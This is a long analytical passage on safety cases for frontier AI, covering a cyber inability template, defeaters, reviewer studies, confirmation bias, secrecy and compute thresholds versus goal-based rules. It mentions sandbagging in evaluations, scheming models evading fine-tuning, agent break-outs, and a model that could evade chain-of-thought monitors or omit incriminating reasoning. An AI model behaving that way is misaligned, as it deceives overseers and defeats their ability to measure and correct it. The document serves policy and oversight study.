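Reasoning is explicit if the author has written down the steps, contestable if someone could challenge a particular step, and contested if someone with access and standing does so. Advocates often write as if each automatically led to the next.

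A Swiss safety case for storing radioactive waste in a clay formation shows that reasoning can be explicit without being open to challenge. The case says it treats uncertainties with "a pessimistic or conservative approach", but Greenwell, Knight and colleagues point out in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that it gives no evidence for this. A panel of experts also chose which scenarios to study, and the case does not mention the ones they rejected. Both steps are written down, but critics have nothing to check them against. To make a step open to challenge, the author has to define the terms, make the claim specific enough to be false, and produce evidence that others can inspect.

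Challenging a safety argument also requires someone with the expertise and time to examine it, access to the evidence, and standing, meaning that the decision-maker has to respond to that person's points. The developer of Juniper, the invented chatbot from the earlier sections, could write a perfectly clear argument and file it without anyone reviewing it.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew up an argument that a developer could fill in for its own system. It is an inability argument about cyberattacks, and they offer it as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety. In simplified form:

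- Top claim: deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Conventional attacks: the system would not uplift attackers who use known techniques, even without safeguards.
    - Risk model: it cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
      - Proxy tasks: it stays within set thresholds on two suites of test tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
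        - Result: it did not score higher than the baseline for a cybersecurity apprentice. Evidence: the scores and a second review of them.
        - Elicitation: the testers drew out its full ability. Evidence: records of how they tried, and monitoring of new techniques.
      - Adequacy: the tasks and thresholds are good stand-ins for real attacks. Evidence: experiments and expert opinion.
    - Further risk models, and a claim that the developer has chosen the right ones.
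  - Novel attacks: the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Evidence: monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.
  - Coverage: conventional and novel attacks together include every relevant attack. Assumption.

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in tiers, and a system gives "uplift" if it raises an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A cybersecurity apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The risk model therefore concerns a system that would let the data analyst attack a power grid as competently as the apprentice could.

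Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous under the others. The tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the system must find a hidden string of characters in a practice target. They are easy to score because the system either finds the string or does not.

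The top claim contains no number. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than exists. Leaving out a number avoids the gap at the top of Juniper's tree, but people can disagree about what "unacceptable" means.

### The weak points

The safety case depends heavily on the claim that the test tasks are adequate. To set the thresholds, the developer needs to know how well data analysts and apprentices do on the tasks without AI. An experiment is the best way to find out, but its participants do not have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues also warn that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which the system does badly, and that adding up scores might miss abilities that matter only in combination.

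The elicitation claim can fail through poor testing or through sandbagging, in which the system deliberately underperforms. Under the most demanding standard, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a hostile state might get more out of the system than the testers did by training it on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds low enough to leave a margin. They simply assume no other important way to underestimate a system exists.

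The template is explicit enough that a reader can also find flaws it does not list. It gives no evidence for the coverage claim, on the ground that conventional and novel attacks are opposites, which would make the claim true by logic. But it defines a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood techniques already observed, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that a researcher has published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition.

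The threshold has a smaller flaw. A system passes if it scores no higher than an apprentice, so one that matched the apprentice would pass even though it could bring the data analyst up to that level.

The focus on the easiest risk models is more worrying. A system that cannot turn a data analyst into an apprentice might still help an experienced professional, who can ask it better questions and recognise a good answer. "Uplift" also measures only skill. If a criminal gang used the system to run a thousand times as many attacks of the same quality, the system would have given no uplift by this measure. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for further work. They also leave out attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they called speculative in 2024. This is a serious omission for newer systems, given the break-outs by AI agents that British MPs have since cited.

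### When the evidence changes

Suppose a developer fills in the template and releases its system. Three months later, a hobbyist publishes software that lets the system plan its work in stages, and with this help the system scores well above an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities.

The original score is still correct, but the claim that the testers drew out the system's full ability is now false. Without that claim, the score no longer supports the claim about proxy tasks. The claims about the data analyst and conventional attacks then lose their support in turn, and finally so does the top claim. The developer can see what to repair. It could retest the system with the new software, or concede that the system has the ability and argue that its safeguards are good enough. A test report alone would still contain a correct score, with no sign that the score had lost its meaning.

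This works only for connections that the author has drawn. The new software might also make unfamiliar attacks more likely, but the template doesn't connect the elicitation claim to the claim about novel attacks, so someone following the lines in the diagram would not think to re-examine the second claim.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that a data analyst has used the system to break into a water company. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the testers having used an older version of the system. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt an inference, such as the practice targets being very different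 from a water company's network.

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters for their template. One is that harm from a new kind of attack might come faster than the monitoring can catch it. Another is that a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. They leave it to whoever writes a full safety case to deal with these defeaters.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way to deal with doubts in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen existing assurance cases (the broader family to which safety cases belong) struggle with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how the method handles a doubt:

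1. Someone attaches the doubt to a particular part of the argument. That part, and every claim that depends on it, now counts as "unsupported".
2. Someone investigates the doubt and writes a small argument for or against it.
3. If the doubt is right, the developers change the case and perhaps the system. If it is wrong, they keep the refutation on file for later reviewers. If it is right but minor, they may accept it as a residual risk, provided they justify that decision.

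In one example, an electrician argues that a new light is working because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A reviewer doubts that this covers everything, since any of the three could fail next week. The doubt leaves the top claim, that the light is working, unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. The electrician must then extend the argument to cover the future. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which is so well founded that no credible new information would change the judgement.

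In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the cyber template. They expanded the claim about novel attacks, the part of the template that Feakins and colleagues later criticised for having no argument linking the evidence to the claim. The expanded claim is that the company can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three supporting claims, including that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day and that the company takes the system offline within a day of the top claim becoming false.

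Once written down, these claims look doubtful. Attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without anyone noticing, and executives might hesitate over the cost of a shutdown. Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about detection is quite likely to be right, and they say the case fails if that doubt is significant and nobody can resolve it. Treating it as a minor residual risk does not help much, because the developer would have to assess the risk from an undetected attack that nobody has yet imagined.

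Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify confidence, giving the three claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent, and the reasoning that joins them is certain, multiplying the probabilities gives about 43% confidence in the claim they support. Without assuming independence, adding up the doubts (40%, 10% and 20%) guarantees only 30% confidence. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each, and a full safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues note that confidence might be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim, since they would not all have to succeed.

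It is unclear where such probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts and estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates for seven of them ranged from 62% to 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a scheming model could get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can agree and still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues had checked the method on 100 general forecasting questions, which is weak evidence that it works for cybersecurity.

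*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* makes the wider criticism that proponents of such techniques usually present a plausible example instead of a controlled experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues use confidence figures mainly to see where more work is needed, not to decide whether a case succeeds, and this is a more defensible use.

The software from Bloomfield and colleagues flags a claim that has no support, but it treats each completed step as sound until someone attaches a defeater, which is a recorded reason to doubt the argument. They expect developers and evaluators to check every step, but if nobody does, a complete argument gets the same result as one that has survived a hostile review. The regimes that advocates of safety cases admire instead presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. An AI regulator who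 used the software would therefore need separate proof that somebody had looked for defeaters.

### How well reviewers find flaws

Greenwell and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in real safety arguments. From eight publicly available arguments, they chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One was for the Swiss waste store, one was for a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them, and one came from a preliminary study that treated the whole airspace as one system. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked the faulty reasoning and then agreed on a final list.

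| Argument | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Flaws in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Waste store | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Some of the flaws were basic. The aircraft separation case used four statements to support a claim that there was enough evidence for the design of flight crew training, but three of them stated only that someone had specified parts of the training. The whole-airspace study argued that the entire airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another.

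The study supports the claim that reviewers can find flaws in an explicit argument, but it also suggests that a single reviewer will miss many. In the whole-airspace study, Reviewer B found eight flaws, including only four of the ten that Reviewer A found. If B caught the same share of all the flaws, there were about 20 in total, six of which neither reviewer found. This estimate is rough because some flaws are easier to see than others. In the aircraft separation case, the reviewers agreed on only four of 29 flaws, but this overstates their disagreement because one bad inference recurred many times and Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few.

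The two reviewers found by far the fewest flaws in the prose argument, perhaps because it was better (both found it the most compelling) or because flaws are harder to see in prose than in diagrams. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give reviewers the same flawed argument in both forms. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, but these were meant to test whether a list of 33 common fallacies helps reviewers, not whether diagrams do. Advocates can say that reviewers find real errors in safety cases, but this study does not show that they find more than they would in an ordinary report.

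A regulator would also have to pay for the reviewing, and using two reviewers per case would roughly double the cost. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues describe this reviewing as manual, often labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who thinks safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, argued in 2011 that they are prone to confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to other evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this first among her criticisms and notes that they closely match Charles Haddon-Cave's findings about the Nimrod, the RAF aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave wrote that its safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually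 worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the broader problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

A biased author could skew a safety case built on the cyber template in many ways. Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer choosing proxy tasks that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability. They also imagine designers who assume that AI systems lack this ability and build an evaluation whose results would then support that assumption.

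Supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, though they reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

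Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aerospace designs are not badly affected too. A related message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that companies submit the same cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors. These are impressions, and an assessor who shared the presenter's mindset would probably not notice it.

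The comparison is still fair because Juniper's developer could choose easy tests whether it wrote a safety case or only a test report. With a safety case, it would have to defend that choice, which helps, but it would also have a stronger reason to make the document persuasive. None of these papers measured which effect is larger.

Advocates propose several remedies, starting with having other people argue against the safety case. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because a prosecutor is biased the other way. In their scheme, the case's writers challenge it first, then experts elsewhere in the company, and then outsiders, with revisions after each round. OpenAI's counter-report to its own safety cases follows the same idea. As evidence, Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a missile defence system might launch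 a missile inadvertently. Someone involved credited this finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

But a court also has a judge with no stake in the result. When a company decides for itself whether to release a product, the judge is its senior management, who usually want to release it. The prosecutor also needs resources comparable to the defence's, and a few outsiders with two weeks have far fewer than the team that built the system.

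Another remedy is "eliminative argumentation", in which the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this as a useful guard against complacency, though they prefer positive arguments. The method may change how an author thinks, but it leaves the author's motives in place, so a developer eager to release Juniper could list only the dangers it already knew how to dismiss.

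Independent review corrects the writer's bias but only partly answers the suggestion that Rae reported. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may test every branch without asking whether any are missing. A regulator could reduce this danger by having reviewers list the risks they expect before they read the safety case.

Developers can also keep a record of doubts about their safety case. One method described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports confidence as the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised, so an author could improve the score by raising and resolving trivial doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls such doubts "confidence-inflating" defeaters and warns of them. It proposes recording the severity of each doubt, the reason for including it and, above all, the reason for dismissing it. A later reviewer can then check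 whether the developer dismissed a serious doubt too easily.

### Who can contest a confidential case

All these remedies depend on somebody other than the author reading the case. Buhl and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of safety cases compared with rules, which are usually public and fairly short, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, think safety cases are for now probably most useful for decisions inside companies, though they can imagine developers sharing them with third parties and publishing them in some form later.

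Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Juniper's safety case contains a study of how a chatbot could help someone plan a biological attack, and publishing that would be reckless. If the test tasks became public, a future model might learn the answers in training, and its scores would then mean little. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which deserve less weight from a regulator.

The people who could contest a confidential safety case differ in their access to it and their standing to challenge it. An employee may see everything, but she works for the company whose product she is criticising. An outside evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. The law can give a regulator both access and standing, and a regulator may also know things the developer does not. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some methods of cyberattack secret, so a developer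 working alone could leave an important one out of its risk models. They suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to fill the gap.

Members of the public can contest only what the developer publishes, but a developer could publish the claims, definitions, assumptions and links between them while withholding the test tasks and detailed results. Anyone who reads the definitions can see the flaw in the template's coverage claim. But a reviewer also needs the records of individual test runs to tell whether the testers stopped too early, and Goemans and colleagues want developers to submit those records to independent review.

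Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators compensate for secrecy by publishing guidance on how they review cases, explaining individual decisions and submitting to audits. Outsiders could then judge whether the regulator's method was sensible, though not whether the regulator had caught the errors in Juniper's case.

Publishing a safety case lets the public read it but doesn't require the developer to respond to criticism. A university researcher might publish an objection that undermines Juniper's argument, and the company could ignore it. A regulator could change this by requiring developers to record serious outside objections as defeaters and resolve them before renewing a safety case. Under Assurance 2.0, one unanswered objection would leave the top claim unsupported. A competitor could exploit that by filing dozens of weak objections, so the regulator would need staff who could tell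 which ones deserved an answer.

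## The argument that fixed technical requirements go out of date

Advocates of goal-based safety cases also argue that AI changes so quickly that a technical requirement suited to this year's frontier models may not suit next year's. Lord Robens and Lord Cullen made similar complaints about British rules for factories and oil platforms, where technology changed far more slowly.

The argument has four premises:

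1. To write a prescriptive rule, a regulator has to name a proxy, something measurable that stands in for risk.
2. The link between the proxy and the risk shifts as the technology changes.
3. Regulators revise rules more slowly than the link shifts.
4. A goal stated as an outcome stays valid however the technology changes.

If these premises are true, a regulator should set the goal and leave the developer to choose and justify the means. But each premise has exceptions, and these help show which rules would last.

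### What regulators check instead of risk

Officials cannot directly measure the probability that a chatbot will help someone kill thousands of people, so a regulator who wants a specific rule has to base it on something they can check, such as the amount of computation used in training, a test score, or the use of a particular technique. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring developers to fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. Such a rule makes sense only as long as models trained this way are safer.

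The argument that specific rules go out of date applies to those meant to make systems safe or identify unsafe ones. It has much less force against rules that gather information. For example, when a law requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, the regulator wants the information in the reports and doesn't use their arrival as a proxy for safety.

Safety cases need proxies too. The one for Juniper, the invented chatbot, uses test tasks that Juniper failed. If Parliament wrote those tasks into a statute, they would be a prescriptive rule. They would go out of date just as quickly in a safety case, but the developer could replace them there without waiting for Parliament.

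### Training compute and reasoning models

The best-documented example in AI of a proxy going out of date is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators chose it because of scaling laws, which describe how models get predictably better at predicting text as training compute increases. Better prediction tends to go with greater capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a Biden administration executive order required developers to report models above 10^26. Even then the link to risk was indirect. Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

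The EU passed the AI Act in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its scores improved as it used more inference compute, the computation spent running the model, which a training threshold does not count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares a high-effort version of o1 with GPT-4o, a similar model without the extra reasoning. With a small amount of additional compute, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%.

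Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much compute in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold. If the model then uses ten times as much compute on each answer, it could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. By February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned that the change threatened the legal regime governments were still building.

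Researchers disagree about how badly inference scaling undermines training compute thresholds. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, argues that a model trained below a threshold can match frontier capability if it has enough inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published benchmark results and found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, and that the gains from extra inference levelled off. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but those token counts differ by a factor of only 14. On either figure, a developer can substitute inference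 for training, but the inference required rises quickly as training compute falls.

These findings are compatible if the threshold fails mainly for models trained just below it. Those models can probably perform like models above it, while models trained far below it probably cannot. A regulator could lower the threshold to leave a margin, but it would then cover more models.

Ruiloba Portilla was more worried about inference during training. A developer can have a model reason at length, collect its best answers, and train another model of about the same size on them. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3, the successor to o1, partly on o1's output. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether developers repeat this process to keep improving their models, but he found that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year,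 which makes such training data much cheaper to produce. A regulator would then have to decide whether the computation used to produce the data counts towards the threshold.

The same threshold can also become too strict. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies can cross a limit that once applied only to the leading companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that this was perhaps the most common criticism of the compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators amended the bill to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

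There is good evidence that the link between training compute and capability has shifted. But this supports goal-based regulation less than it seems to, because legislators have mostly used compute to decide which models a law covers. A law that required safety cases would still have to specify who must write them, and a compute threshold used for that purpose would also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on characteristics of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. That approach would work equally well for a law full of detailed rules.

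An outdated compute limit would matter more if the limit were itself the safety measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. If a developer could build a dangerous model with less compute, that agreement would fail at its main purpose, whereas under the EU's threshold the developer would only escape some extra duties.

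### Tests and safeguards that lose their meaning

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by testing capability directly. A rule requiring stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 60% on GPQA Diamond would have covered the high-effort o1 and left out GPT-4o, whatever the two had cost to train. But a test stops being useful once most new models do well on it, because it can barely distinguish a model that scores 95% from a much more capable successor. The mathematics scores that Epoch AI compared went from 50% to 95% among models released within about a year. A limit of 80% on that test would soon have covered nearly every leading model, including many that posed little danger.

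A model's test results depend on the prompts and tools used as well as on the questions. Schuett and colleagues note that the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ a lot between models, and that the developer's staff usually know the most about it. A regulator who prescribed the prompts and tools used to test a 2024 model might therefore underestimate a 2026 model's abilities, even with new questions.

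Safeguards can also become less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, if a regulator had made such monitoring compulsory in 2025, OpenAI could have complied in the same way for both models and got less protection from it with Astra.

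The case also provides the best reply for defenders of rules. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm among safety experts about Astra's "looped" design, in which a model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for how easy chains of thought must be to monitor.

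Such a standard would try to stop the technology from changing in a dangerous direction. Companies choose their designs partly in response to the rules, so regulators can influence technical change as well as react to it, which the obsolescence argument leaves out. A developer that knew in advance that opaque reasoning was forbidden would have a reason not to build a model around it. Under a purely goal-based regime, each developer could decide that its other safeguards justified a little less transparency, and the whole industry might drift towards models that nobody can monitor.

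An advocate could answer that a regulator may reject safety cases for opaque models, or adopt a specific rule against them, since Buhl and colleagues would allow regulators to mandate particular safeguards. The rule seems better here, because rejection would come only after a company had paid for the training. But the rule might also exclude an opaque future design that was safer for other reasons.

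### How fast the technology outruns a revision

Suppose a regulator takes two years to revise a rule, and AI models can complete one-hour tasks when drafting begins. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double six times during the revision, and models will be able to complete 64-hour tasks by the end. If it doubles every seven months, they will be able to complete tasks of about 11 hours.

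This arithmetic measures capability, but risk also depends on who has access to the model, how well the safeguards work and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The growth might hardly affect the risk of a biological attack if the attackers' main difficulty was laboratory work that the model could not help with, but it might raise the risk a great deal if the model could now do the one step that had been stopping them. Ord describes how a need for more inference compute could lower one risk and raise another. If good performance requires a lot of inference compute, stealing a model's weights becomes less attractive to someone who wants to run it on a large scale. But someone who needs only a few answers about chemical or biological weapons can afford the computation, and more models become good enough to give those answers.

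The two-year delay is also an assumption. British safety regulations took longer in Robens's day, but the delay depends on the type of rule. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, agency regulations and voluntary standards. Legislation usually takes longest to update. Standards can also be slow, particularly if many parties have to agree, and the speed of agencies varies between countries. EU law lets the European Commission change non-essential parts of legislation through "delegated acts". If officials could revise a rule every six months, task length would grow about 2.8-fold between revisions, assuming it doubles every four months. A rule with a sensible margin might cope with that.

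The premise that requirements are slow to revise is therefore strong for technical details in a statute and much weaker for details that an agency can change. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating would be easy even for an agency with the power to do it. A new government may also repeal a requirement, whether it is a rule or a goal. The Biden administration issued its executive order in late 2023, and its successor rescinded it before the reporting threshold had much chance to become obsolete.

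### Keeping a safety case current

A limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event means the same thing for a reasoning model as for any other. It stays current partly because it doesn't specify what the developer must do. The developer has to supply details such as tests, thresholds and safeguards in its safety case, and those go out of date just as they would in a rule. Juniper's safety case was meant to cover twelve months, and task length would grow eightfold in that time if it doubled every four months.

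One remedy is a dynamic safety case, which the developer keeps up to date by monitoring the system. In the basic method Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer picks measurable indicators for the claims in its argument, tracks them after release, and decides in advance which results would require an update. It might also update at fixed intervals, or after an event such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Their sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and added software, and another for further training. Once the system's improvements exceed these buffers, the developer must write a new case.

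Suppose Juniper's developer adds a claim that the chatbot refuses at least 99.5% of dangerous requests. Each month its staff send 10,000 test requests, so the claim allows Juniper to answer at most 50. In April it answers 80. The claim is now false, and the developer must repair the safeguard, find other support for its conclusion, or withdraw the chatbot. If the law had only required the developer to train Juniper to refuse such requests, the developer would still be complying.

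The advantage depends on choosing good indicators, and an indicator is another proxy that can fail. Suppose Juniper's developer counts the alarms from a program that reads the chatbot's chain of thought, and a new version sets off half as many. Juniper might be behaving better, or it might have become better at leaving incriminating thoughts out. To tell the difference, the developer would need other evidence, such as a count of how many planted cases of misbehaviour the program catches. OpenAI drew the related lesson from Astra that developers need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

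Somebody also has to make the developer act on bad results. A company that selects its own indicators has a commercial reason to choose ones that seldom require an update, and to treat a month of bad results as a fluke. A regulator could require that it approve the indicators and limits beforehand. Each limit would then work much like a prescriptive rule, but it would be written for a single system and be easier to change.

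### Rules and safety cases compared

Durability is only one of nine factors in the comparison that Buhl and colleagues make between specific rules and safety cases.

| Factor | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Can become outdated and be hard to change | Developers can use methods that suit the current system |
| Innovation | Little reason to go beyond what the rules require | Developers can propose better practices |
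| Responsibility | The regulator must identify adequate practices | The developer must identify them |
| Transparency | Usually public, clear and fairly short | May be long, technical and partly secret |
| Consistency | Officials apply the same test to everyone | Much depends on the regulator's judgement |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower, unless the rules are badly written | Often higher, with less legal certainty |
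| Gaming | Firms may exploit loopholes | A weak case may pass review |
| Industry influence | Firms may lobby while officials write the rules | Reviewers have more room to do favours, and may depend on firms for knowledge |
| Cost to the regulator | Expensive to write and update, cheaper to check | Possibly cheaper to set up, expensive to review |

Buhl and colleagues count durability, innovation and responsibility in favour of safety cases, and transparency, consistency and the developer's costs against them. They think the remaining three considerations could count for or against safety cases.

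Durability is the advantage that depends most on rapid change. If AI progress slowed sharply, experts would have time to agree on good practices and officials would have time to write them down. A slowdown would weaken the argument about responsibility less, since developers would still know more about their own systems. The disadvantages in the table would remain at any speed of progress. An argument for goal-based regulation that relies mainly on obsolescence therefore depends on progress staying fast, or at least hard to predict.

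### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose that legislators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent third parties closely watch how developers comply. Governments would urgently build up their regulators' expertise, and requirements would probably become more specific as good practices emerged. In the early stage, a safety case would be one way for a developer to show that it is complying.

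Under the proposal, policymakers would decide how specific to make each requirement by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether a particular action clearly reduces it, how important legal certainty is, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. They would then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details, depending on which has the knowledge and can update the requirement easily enough.

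Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to a list of safety practices that the British government published in 2023. They would keep requirements for testing dangerous capabilities abstract for now, because the science is immature. They would also keep requirements for preventing misuse abstract. Developers had relied on human feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but by 2024 newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A law that prescribed human feedback would have discouraged developers from switching. Security requirements could be moderately specific, since much is already known about protecting computer systems in general but less about attacks unique to AI. They think reporting requirements can already be quite specific.

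The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
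- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The obsolescence argument depends on the first two assumptions. The third, the mismatch of incentives, supports the proposal less than its inclusion in the list suggests. Schuett and colleagues admit that it might favour rules, because companies with mismatched incentives shouldn't be trusted to interpret principles, or it might favour principles, because those companies would look for loopholes in rules. They think it at least shows that developers need close supervision. They also accept that a system with more rules might be better if policymakers reject one or more of the assumptions.

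Regulation can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules but moved towards principles from the 1990s, after Three Mile Island and other accidents had shown that the rules were not preventing major accidents. Companies had also found the rules a heavy burden. Schuett and colleagues caution that these regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators have started with less expertise, which is a reason to be even more hesitant about setting detailed rules early.

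The schedule has no clear point at which a practice is mature enough to become a rule. If the technology keeps changing as quickly as the obsolescence argument assumes, best practices might never settle, and the temporary reliance on principles could become permanent. Buhl and colleagues suggest adopting fixed rules only for systems behind the frontier, which avoids some of this problem because reviewers will have had time to study those systems. But an old model can gain abilities when users give it more inference compute or better software. A rule for models of a certain capability would therefore need to specify how much of this help testers must give a model before classifying it.

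### Certainty, enforcement and duties that age well

A driver can tell from her speedometer whether she is obeying a 70-mile-per-hour limit. If the law required her to "drive at a reasonable speed", an example that Schuett and colleagues use, she might learn what it meant only when a police officer stopped her. Similarly, Juniper's developer could spend a year on training and a safety case, then discover that the regulator had a different idea of acceptable risk. Cautious companies might spend too much on compliance and bold ones too little.

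Schuett and colleagues, like Buhl and colleagues, reply that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with the uncertainty. That is fair with regard to the developers' finances, provided the law continues to cover only such companies. But the public also benefits from a clear law. To punish a company for breaking a vague duty, a regulator must persuade a court that the company's practices were inadequate, and a rich company can afford to contest that for years.

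Enforcement would probably also vary between officials. The two researchers who looked for flaws in real safety arguments often marked different flaws, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same case. Regulators can reduce this variation by publishing standard forms of argument that they will normally accept, an option that Buhl and colleagues allow for. Companies would copy those forms, and an outdated form could then do as much harm as an outdated rule, especially if reviewers approved arguments that used it out of habit.

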